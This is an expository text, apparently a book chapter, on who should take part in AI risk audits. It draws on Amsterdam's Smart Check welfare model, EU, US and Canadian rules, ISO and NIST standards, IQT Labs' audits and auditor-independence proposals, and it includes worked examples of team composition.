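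A right to block is the strongest reply and the hardest to justify in every case. It would protect a minority that elected politicians easily overlook. But a small appointed council could use it to preserve a worse system, such as one in which caseworkers wrongly flag more women, and voters couldn't remove the council's members. A compromise would let the appointed council suspend a project until elected politicians have publicly debated the council's objections and voted. In Amsterdam, that debate could have happened in the spring of 2022, a year before the elected council heard about Smart Check and before the city spent money on a pilot.

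### Who speaks for a group

The choice of representatives matters more when they hold any of these powers. Van der Vliet told the journalists that everyone on the Participation Council opposed Smart Check, but that doesn't mean all 35,000 welfare recipients did. Someone who had just been through a pointless home visit might have welcomed a model that promised fewer of them, while another recipient might have feared any automated score. Experienced advocates understand the system better than most recipients do, but they may also have firmer opinions.

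In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. For a year the city consulted client organisations without formal rules.

The successor council has six to twelve members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive chose the first members and wrote the job description. The rules bar anyone who sat on the old council, so the new one gains new people but loses those who remember earlier promises. City staff help members understand policy and will write up their advice. This makes it easier for people without office experience to take part, but it also makes the council rely on the organisation it advises.

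In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened the council to former clients, professionals and volunteers who know many clients. The city now aims for at least six members who are current clients or represent a client organisation, which could be only half of the council when all twelve seats are filled. The other members may give better-informed advice, but an auditor should report whether an objection came from people who live on welfare or from people who work with them.

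People in the same group often disagree because their interests conflict. Amsterdam's reweighting helped applicants with a migration background and made things worse for full-time parents, and many people belong to both groups. De Zwart warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. One representative for "welfare recipients" can't settle such a conflict for all of them, and a majority vote would favour the larger group.

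An auditor can meet the groups separately, ask each what it would lose under the different options, and report minority views in full. For the housing association's subletting model, the auditor might hold one meeting with tenants who want fewer illegal sublets in their building and another with tenants who often have relatives to stay, since an inspector could mistake those relatives for subtenants. The second group may be small, but its members would have to face the inspections.

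Sometimes the group also disputes the auditor's definition of harm. Zhao and colleagues note that standard approaches to fairness may ignore how an Indigenous community defines bias, and that many communities want to keep ownership of their data and control its use. They recommend treating an audit as a community process in which members help decide who takes part and what the audit should achieve. The Hawai'i team had worked with its partner schools for years. An auditor with a six-week contract can't build that kind of relationship, but can hire someone the community already trusts. Before the first meeting, the auditor can also agree with community members on who will own the recordings.

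## What laws and standards say about who takes part

Amsterdam's executive had to weigh the Participation Council's advice because a city ordinance required it. Few organisations that use AI have a similar duty. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards unconditionally requires an AI risk audit to include affected people, though several recommend consulting them. Most of the binding duties concern professionals, such as the independent auditor of a hiring tool.

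### The EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they risk and how humans will oversee the system. It must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain, and send the results of the assessment to the regulator.

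The article does not require the deployer to talk to the people it lists. Only Recital 96 raises that idea, stating that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it but creates no duty, so a compliance officer could complete the whole assessment alone.

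The recital mentions housing as a public service, so a housing association probably counts as a public service provider. But the duty applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Labelling repairs probably isn't listed. The subletting model might be, if the regulator treats a social tenancy as a public benefit that the association can take away. Even then, the association would not have to ask tenants with visiting relatives before writing that they risk a needless inspection.

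EU data protection law goes slightly further by requiring an organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". Since July 2026, deployers have been able to reuse relevant parts of that assessment in their fundamental rights assessment. The second assessment could therefore include tenants' views gathered for the first, but the association initially judges whether asking them is appropriate.

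The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Many guides still give August 2026 as the duty's start date. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that launched a successor to Smart Check today would not yet have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act.

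Critics wanted stronger rules even before the delay. The Spanish consumer federation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), objects to the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. ENNHRI's *Statement on ensuring effective Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025), from Europe's network of national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory process to fill the gap in guidance. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is responsible for writing a standard questionnaire. Including a question about whom the deployer consulted and what changed as a result would probably influence more deployers than a recital does.

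Workers will have a firmer right, but only to information. Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the housing association used such a system to evaluate its plumbers, it would have to tell them and their union in advance, but the AI Act wouldn't entitle the union to see test results or block the system. Other EU or national laws may go further and require employers to consult workers, and Recital 92 leaves any such duty intact. Deployers of Annex III systems must also inform people when they use the system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so a tenant would at least know that there was a score to complain about.

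The same article requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher who understands the labels but isn't allowed to override them would not meet this requirement. A separate duty, already in force, covers staff's general understanding of AI. The July regulation relaxed this duty: employers must now support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

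The Act's most detailed rule about expertise applies to notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Article 31 requires them to have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with relevant experience. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and they may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*. Among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently check only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, so companies that sell software for hiring or welfare decisions assess their own products.

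Davis and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for giving little guidance on who should take part in audits, where in a system audits should take place and what they should assess. Civil society has seats on the Advisory Forum, which advises the AI Office and member states' representatives on applying the Act. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) describes the forum as the only formal body through which the Act gives civil society a mandated role. Forum members can press for a better questionnaire, but they don't sit on the teams that audit particular systems.

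### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) separates a company's own risk assessment from an outside audit. The act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. Their providers must assess the systemic risks from each service's design, algorithms and use, and then take measures to reduce them.

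At least once a year, an outside organisation audits the provider's compliance at the provider's expense. The auditor must be independent, with proven risk management expertise and technical competence, and its fee can't depend on the result. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how to check that an auditor meets these conditions before the work begins. None of the conditions requires the auditor to include users or people the platform has harmed.

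Those people belong in the company's own assessment. According to Recital 90, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, providers should test their assumptions with the groups most affected. Where appropriate, they should involve representatives of users and of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. "Should" is stronger than the "could" in the AI Act, but both words appear in recitals, which are not binding.

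Companies can therefore consult widely, barely at all, or in ways outsiders cannot judge. CDT's *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024) calls on platforms to disclose the size and type of their consultations, who took part, and how participants influenced the result. It also calls for participants to be told how the platforms used their advice. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) later analysed three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* reports that ECNL found five major gaps and considers the assessments, in their current form, unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

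These gaps also matter for the AI Act because, when an AI system is part of a very large platform, regulators are to start from the platform's DSA assessments and audits. If a company never asked the people its algorithm affects, a regulator who relies on its assessment may not learn their views.

### California and Canada

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require a risk assessment when a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, for example on housing, jobs or health care. Employees whose work includes processing the personal data in question must contribute to the assessment. For instance, the person who decides how to collect tenants' data must tell whoever conducts the assessment how it is collected. Someone who helps decide whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment.

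Unlike many other laws, this rule brings product staff and a decisionmaker into the assessment. The business may, but need not, invite outside experts on bias, consumers whose data it wants to use, or groups that represent those consumers. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and is still going on. The regulations concern privacy risks and cover for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so a non-profit landlord would usually fall outside them.

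Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. From the second level up, the department must obtain a peer review. This normally means consulting at least one qualified expert, but the highest level requires at least two. The experts can come from universities, non-governmental organisations, specialist companies or other parts of government. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary before it starts using the system.

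Publication gives the reviewers some influence, because a department that ignores a serious objection must do so publicly. But a review by one professor of statistics could satisfy the rule at the second level, even if the main problem is that applicants don't understand the form. The questionnaire asks whom the department consulted inside and outside government, but the directive doesn't require the department to include affected people in the peer review.

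### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers more of the roles an audit needs than any of the laws above. Its first version, from January 2023, recommends that a team diverse in disciplines, experience and demographics inform decisions about risk. Organisations should also have a way to collect and use feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system.

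NIST's AI framework recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also recommends consulting domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk could follow the framework and consult few of them. The framework is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so some of this wording may change.

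Three joint ISO and IEC standards are relevant to who takes part. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that adopts it must work out which interested parties matter and what they require, ensure that its staff are competent, and choose impartial internal auditors. It can meet these requirements without inviting any affected person to an audit. A certificate shows the housing association that a supplier has such a management system, but not that anybody has tested the product with tenants.

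ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and society. It encourages organisations to draw on different kinds of expertise and on the views of interested parties, but doesn't require them to. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) is for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors need knowledge of both AI and management systems, though this knowledge can be spread across a team. This makes it harder for a firm that knows only management systems to certify an AI developer, but it doesn't bring the developer's users into the audit.

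### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit the automated tools they use to screen candidates for a job or promotion, but they can meet the audit requirement with little more than a calculation. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that employers must commission an audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The city has enforced these rules since July 2023.

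The auditor's main task is to compute impact ratios. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 30 of the women and 50 of the men for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 50%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6 for women, and 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.0 for men.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

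Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the tool still complies with Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination continue to apply.

An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that selected applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.0 in a large sample. The required categories leave out age and disability, so an employer could publish good figures for a video interview tool that rejects people with a speech impairment. The calculation doesn't cover what recruiters do with the scores, or who gave up on the application form before being scored.

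The city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers, which can also hide a problem. If one employer's tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and a second employer's tool selects 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, together they select 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men. The pooled ratio is 1.0, even though women are selected less often at one company and men at the other.

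The law requires no outside participant except the independent auditor. The auditor does not have to interview a recruiter, ask a disabled applicant to try the tool, or speak to the manager who could switch it off. A recruiter might mention that nobody reads applications below a certain score, and an applicant might explain that the program timed out while a screen reader was still reading the question aloud. Either fact could matter more to a rejected candidate than the published ratio.

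Few employers have published even the ratio. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

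*Auditing Work*, another study from 2024, suggests why the law hasn't worked better. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors and disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law required auditors to be independent but did not settle what they must know or be able to see.

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation, while the comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC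 Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were potential violations, so they don't give a reliable rate of lawbreaking, but they suggest that the department's reviews missed a lot.

The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Job applicants often did not know that AI was screening them, according to a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers that disclose least. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should lead employers to publish more ratios, but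 it won't broaden what the audits must cover.

### Whether to prescribe the team

One response to New York's experience is to require by law that the missing people take part. An employer who may choose between a calculation alone and a calculation with interviews has an obvious reason to choose the calculation alone, which costs less. Voluntary commitments don't solve this, and the White House Accord leaves open who is qualified to assess a company's controls. A law that required a domain expert and someone from an affected group would at least prevent audits by statisticians alone.

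The objection to fixing a list of roles in law is that companies would produce attendance lists. The housing association could invite one tenant to the last meeting and report that affected people took part. The law would then allow the participation without influence that critics have described elsewhere. A fixed list would also suit some systems badly, because an audit of a brain-scan tool needs a radiologist and perhaps a patient, while an audit of a tool that times plumbers needs a plumber. Small organisations might spend their whole budget on including everyone the list requires.

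Both sides have a point, and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. New York's experience shows that a narrow legal definition allows narrow audits, but not that a prescribed team would have found more discrimination. The DSA assessments show that outsiders can learn little when consultation is optional and companies disclose little about it, but not what compulsory consultation would have achieved.

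A more promising rule would set the questions an audit must answer and the evidence it needs, and let the auditor choose whom to involve. For the repair service, the law could require evidence of how long tenants with different needs wait, how dispatchers use the labels, and who can stop the service. An auditor could hardly gather this evidence without talking to tenants, dispatchers and the director. The audit would also have to record each participant's main objections and the decisionmaker's reply, much as CDT wants platforms to explain what their consultations changed. A company could still write empty replies, but readers could check the objections and replies as well as the list of participants.

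The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who takes part, and in what | Binding? | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: fundamental-rights assessment | Certain deployers assess the system | From December 2027 | Recommended |
| EU AI Act: use at work | Employers inform workers and their representatives | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Workers informed |
| EU AI Act: notified bodies | Independent technical, legal and scientific staff check certain systems | Yes | Absent |
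| EU data protection assessment | The organisation, advised by its data protection officer if it has one | Yes | Required "where appropriate" |
| DSA: risk assessment | Very large platforms assess their own services | Yes | Recommended |
| DSA: annual audit | An independent, expert auditor checks compliance | Yes | Absent |
| California: risk assessment | Employees involved in the processing contribute, and a decisionmaker approves | Yes | Optional |
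| Canada: peer review | Qualified experts review the system | Yes, for federal departments from level two | Absent |
| New York City: bias audit | An independent auditor calculates impact ratios | Yes | Notified only |
| NIST framework | A diverse team and independent assessors manage and assess risk | No | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Competent staff and impartial internal auditors run and check the management system | By choice or contract | Needs considered |
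| ISO/IEC 42005 | People with varied expertise assess impacts | No | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors with AI knowledge certify management systems | For bodies certifying under it | Absent |

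## Assembling the team and running the review

Laws and standards rarely say whom to invite, so whoever runs the audit usually has to decide. If the housing association hires an outside firm to audit its repair service, the decision falls to the firm's lead auditor. It is better for the lead auditor to decide first what the audit should find out, and then who would be able to find it, than to take whoever is free that month.

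### From a question to a list of people

The question "Is the repair service safe?" is too vague to show who should be on the team. A team that instead asks "Do tenants with an urgent fault get a visit within a day, whatever language they write in, and can anyone misuse the service to get at their data?" knows it needs a heating engineer, a Polish speaker and a security specialist. A badly chosen question can undermine the rest of the review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed outside assessments may neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems too narrow to change how employers behave.

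The question should also be about a particular use. Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* describes three audits by IQT Labs, part of a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. One examined RoBERTa, a language model with many possible uses. The auditors imagined an analyst using it to pick out the names of people and organisations in documents, so they could judge the consequences of missing a name.

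The lead auditor shouldn't write the question alone. For their October 2026 study of robustness audits, Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 128 practitioners and researchers, of whom 81% agreed that experts should join early and 5% disagreed. In the study, "early" means while the scope, test plan, required evidence and acceptance criteria are still open.

Suppose the data scientists decide that the model passes if 95% of its labels are right. A week later, a heating engineer joins and points out that the other 5% could include every gas leak. The team then has to reopen a criterion that the association has already accepted. If the first results are in, the association may suspect the auditors of changing the criterion to get a worse verdict.

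The survey is weak evidence that early involvement improves audits. Only 8% of the people invited replied, 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience assessing robustness, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. But experts can influence a test plan only if they join before others carry it out.

Respondents gave the least support, 72%, to ranking participants by how much a failure would affect them, what they know and what they can decide. A lead auditor with a limited budget still has to rank them. The director, a dispatcher, a heating engineer and two tenants could help set the question in one morning. The product manager, the vendor's engineer and a security specialist join the next day to map the system. Tenants who will only send test messages needn't come until there is a copy of the service to test.

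To map the system, the group traces one message from a tenant's phone to the plumber's visit and names every program, person and company it passes through. The map helps prevent abstraction errors by showing which parts nobody has examined. Outside suppliers are easy to forget. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement about them only after two respondents noticed it was missing. The auditor should identify these suppliers, consider how a failure or change on their side would affect the service, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion.

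Everyone then lists possible failures on their own before the lead auditor combines the lists. Davis and colleagues found that audits tend to consult a wide range of people to find possible risks, but rely on developers and domain experts to establish whether a risk is real and how serious it is. A tenant can therefore suggest, without having to prove it, that the service ignores messages sent at night. IQT's auditors started each audit by assuming that the tool had flaws and could hurt someone, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

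Next, the lead auditor matches each failure to somebody who could notice it.

| Possible failure | Who could notice it | What they would examine |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels a gas leak routine | Machine-learning researcher, heating engineer | Test messages and past labels |
| The form loses reports from slow typists | Tenant, product specialist | Unfinished reports |
| A former employee can still log in | Security specialist | List of accounts |
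| The vendor changes the model without warning | Vendor's engineer | Version history |
| Tenants without a smartphone give up | Tenants who don't use the service | Their answers in phone interviews |

If the firm employs only machine-learning researchers, it can cover the first row but must recruit for the rest. One person may cover several rows. If the money runs out before the firm finds a security specialist, the report should say that nobody tested the accounts. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise want audits to state how missing expertise limits the audit's conclusions.

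### How the mix of people changes what a team finds

A calculation helps to decide how many people of each kind to recruit. Suppose the members of a team notice a certain fault independently, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The team misses the fault only if every member misses it, which has probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose the repair service has one fault in its model, one in its workflow and one in who has access to the data. A machine-learning reviewer has a 0.5 chance of noticing the model fault, a product specialist has a 0.5 chance of noticing the workflow fault, a security specialist has a 0.5 chance of noticing the access fault, and a user has a 0.3 chance of noticing the workflow fault. Each person has a 0.05 chance of noticing each of the other two faults. The firm could send five machine-learning reviewers, or two of them with a product specialist, a security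 specialist and a user. All the numbers are invented.

| Fault | Chance that five machine-learning reviewers find it | Chance that the mixed team finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% | 1 − 0.5² × 0.95³ = 79% |
| Workflow | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% | 1 − 0.95³ × 0.5 × 0.7 = 70% |
| Access | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% | 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.5 = 59% |
| Average number of faults found | 1.42 | 2.08 |

The mixed team finds more faults on average but is more likely to miss the one in the model, so which team is better depends on how much harm each fault does. If the workflow and access faults are equally harmful, the five machine-learning reviewers are the better choice only when the model fault does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as either of those faults. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it is less likely for a service that books plumbers.

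If the budget allows a sixth person, the mixed team would gain most from a second security specialist, because the access fault is now the one the team is most likely to miss. That specialist would raise the average to 2.31, while a third machine-learning reviewer would raise it only to 2.22.

The calculation overstates how much the team of five similar reviewers would find, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 40% of model faults are of a kind that none of the machine-learning reviewers has learned to look for, and that each reviewer finds the other 60% five times out of six. A single reviewer still finds half of all model faults (0.6 × 5/6), but five together find only about 60%, and adding fifty more would hardly help. The mixed team would find about 64%, provided its three other members still had their separate 5% chances, so it would be slightly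 better even at finding model faults.

Brennen calls one such shared blind spot "Model Groupthink". Many data scientists view AI favorably, and a team with similar backgrounds may value agreement over a legitimate but awkward concern. Mixed teams can also share blind spots, for instance if everyone has read the same optimistic vendor briefing. A lead auditor could replace these invented numbers with measured ones by hiding a few known faults in a copy of the service and recording who finds them.

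### Four perspectives at IQT Labs

IQT Labs carried out its three audits between June 2021 and January 2023. It examined each tool from the perspectives of ethics, bias, security and user experience. The teams included interface designers and legal specialists as well as technical staff.

One of the tools, FakeFinder, detects deepfakes, images or videos manipulated with AI. It combined several models that had done well in a Meta competition. The auditors tested these models for bias with advice from a law firm. One model was more than six times as likely to wrongly flag a video as fake when it showed an East Asian face as when it showed a White face. A good overall accuracy score had hidden this difference.

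When the auditors considered FakeFinder from a user's perspective, they examined the competition's training data. Every labelled deepfake was a face swap, in which one person's face appears on another person's body. Many of the models missed other kinds of deepfake, so the name "deepfake detector" could badly mislead users who trusted it. Calling FakeFinder a face-swap detector would have solved much of the problem without any change to the models.

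The security work depended on particular skills. Two auditors designed attacks on SkyScan, the third tool, which collects and labels images of aircraft. The attacks included sending false GPS signals, which was possible only because one of the auditors knew a lot about hardware. In the RoBERTa audit, the team found a previously unknown flaw in Jupyter, a common program through which people use models. Under some conditions, the flaw could have let an attacker read or change hidden files.

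IQT's method suits a small team because one person can take on more than one perspective. But Brennen works for IQT, and no team of data scientists audited the same tools for comparison, so nobody knows how many of these faults such a team would have missed. The auditors also assessed the interface by imagining themselves as first-time users. This is cheaper than recruiting real ones, but an analyst with a deadline might have struggled with something the auditors found easy.

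### One person who answers for the whole audit

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed rules for auditors of the most capable AI systems. At a minimum, the auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Some subjects, such as biological weapons, require further specialists. A single firm may lack some of these skills, so Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common for now. They also want an accreditation system with endorsements for specialties, in which unaccredited people could still do limited tasks.

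A lead auditor coordinates the specialists and is responsible for the scope, assessments, conclusions and report. If the company has hired security testers under a separate contract, the lead auditor should also see their results and check that there are no gaps between their work and the tests of the AI.

Without such a person, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked. Only 6.9% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed produced a list of tasks or requirements to organise the work. For the repair service, the lead auditor can put a name and a date beside every failure in the table. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing makes it riskier for a lead auditor to act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

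The independence proposals are strictest for the lead auditor, who should not directly own shares in the company under audit. Other team members may own shares but must disclose them. Brundage and colleagues leave open how to treat indirect holdings, such as a fund that tracks the whole stock market.

An auditing firm should not depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could always stay below those limits, because there are so few leading AI companies. A firm whose only clients were the six companies in the White House Accord would exceed both limits even if all six paid the same, since each would supply about 17% of its fees. The firm could lower each client's share by also auditing hospitals and housing associations.

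The auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them financially dependent on the company they examine, and called for progress on this by the end of 2026. The companies in the Accord have instead agreed to hire external auditors themselves by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

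People who move between a company and its auditor should normally wait before working on that company's audit. If a long wait would exclude too many of the few available experts, a recent employee could do one narrow technical task as a subcontractor. A lead auditor who had advised the housing association to buy the repair service should leave the audit to somebody else.

### Insiders give evidence but don't decide

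The people who know a system best often have the most to lose from an unfavorable report. The product manager can explain why the repair service treats doubtful messages as routine, but may also have chosen that default. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement expertise. If outsiders only confirm claims, the company decides which ones they examine.

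One solution is to treat insiders as sources of evidence and give them no vote on the findings. The product manager explains the default, hands over the records and later checks the draft report for factual mistakes. The auditors compare the explanation with complaints and logs. The product manager, the dispatcher, the director and the vendor's engineer all leave the room while the auditors decide whether the default breaks the association's one-day promise.

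Under this rule, outsiders may misread a log that the product manager would have understood at once, and insiders who feel excluded may volunteer less information. Letting insiders correct the draft helps with the first problem. To encourage them to speak, the lead auditor can promise to print any objection next to the finding it concerns.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors inside AI research organisations get an introduction to the organisation before they start, similar to the one for new technical staff. It also proposes rotating auditors so that new people regularly examine each team's work. Rotation wastes some of what the auditors have learned, and replacing half of them at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

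There is no general reason to exclude tenants on the audit team from decisions about findings, since they didn't build the service and can judge its effects on people like themselves. But a tenant who is suing the association over a late repair should give evidence instead of helping to decide.

### Gathering evidence apart and interpreting it together

Before anyone opens a log, the lead auditor and the association agree in writing what each member may see, how long they may keep it and who settles disputes about access. The security specialist needs the list of accounts, but the tenants on the team don't need to read their neighbours' messages. For very sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest a "clean team", a practice borrowed from company mergers in which a small group sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.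 Members of the clean team could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops.

If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, much as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could get a better audit report by withholding its worst records.

The members then gather evidence separately. Each first writes down what they will measure and what would count as a failure, then records their results before hearing anyone else's. If a data scientist announces on the first day that the model works well, a tenant who found the form confusing may keep quiet about it.

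Suppose three members each notice something that seems harmless. The security specialist notes with approval that the form logs tenants out after ten minutes. The product specialist sees that many people stop at the page that asks for the boiler's serial number. A tenant mentions that it took a while to find the number, and that the form was empty afterwards. When they meet, they realise that the form deletes reports from people who are slow to find the number. The product specialist checks the logs and finds that 60 of the 400 reports tenants began last week were lost this way. The machine-learning researcher's test couldn't have revealed the fault, because the lost reports never reached the model.

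### Settling disagreements and severity

Specialists sometimes appear to contradict each other because they are answering different questions. In *A multistage, interdisciplinary approach to AI assessments*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, Flores describes a project that two teams review at once. The privacy team checks whether the AI system uses the data only for its stated purpose, and wants the data moved to a separate table. The security team checks how the data travels, and would leave it in the original table if it is encrypted all the way. The manager who sponsors the project has to explain both opinions to staff.

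The sponsor can resolve the disagreement by asking each team which harm its advice would prevent. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data on its way to the AI system, but the system might still read information it has no reason to use. A separate table keeps that information from the system but doesn't protect the data in transit. The sponsor can therefore use both. If a separate table costs too much, the engineers might be able to hide the unnecessary columns instead. If no affordable measure works, a decisionmaker has to accept the remaining risk or stop the project.

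Flores recommends an AI governance council that organises the reviews, gives the sponsor a single set of instructions and sets each team a deadline. This advice comes from practice, and Flores gives no data on whether councils save time. Because the council is part of the organisation, it can direct project teams but shouldn't be able to overrule an outside auditor.

Audit team members who disagree about a fact can often settle it with another test. If they disagree about what counts as a failure, they can go back to the criteria they agreed on at the start. The lead auditor decides any remaining disagreements, and the report records the dissent. One respondent to Owotogbe and colleagues' survey asked for a record of how auditors resolve conflicting views.

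The company may also dispute a finding. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct errors and, where appropriate, would include its replies in the audit record. Unresolved disputes could go to arbitration, as long as this doesn't significantly delay the audit. *Comprehension Audits* also allows appeals, but when a finding reveals a problem, the team concerned faces consequences until it is fixed.

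Members should rate severity separately before they discuss it. The security specialist might give the lost reports 1 out of 5, because no data leaked, while a tenant gives them 5, because an elderly neighbour went without heating. Averaging these gives 3, which neither of them believes, so it is more useful to ask how many people the fault affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The product specialist can estimate that 60 tenants a week lose a report, and the heating engineer can say how dangerous the delay is for those with urgent faults. The lead auditor then sets the rating and explains it.

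### Reporting and retesting

Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the auditors report what they examined, what they left out and why, how much confidence the reader should have, and what they concluded and recommend. They explain their reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. If the company publishes only a summary, the auditors should confirm that it is fair.

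Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to keep a record of each problem, including the action required and the evidence that it worked, until somebody has resolved the problem or formally accepted it. Once the association has changed the form, the tenant who lost the report should try again and take just as long to find the serial number. A programmer who knows where to look might finish in two minutes and never discover that the form still empties itself.

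### Cost and delay

Five people who each work eight days at £600 a day cost £24,000. A bigger team also spends more time comparing notes, since five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45. If money or time limits the testing, Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to draw conclusions only about what they tested. AI tools can do some of the work, although they may have the same weaknesses as the system under audit. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will decline to examine the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn.

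Separate reviews can slow a launch, as Flores acknowledges, and a sponsor may lose track of who has asked for what. Deadlines help, but a deadline for starting is not enough. The companies in the Accord have a deadline for hiring their auditors, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

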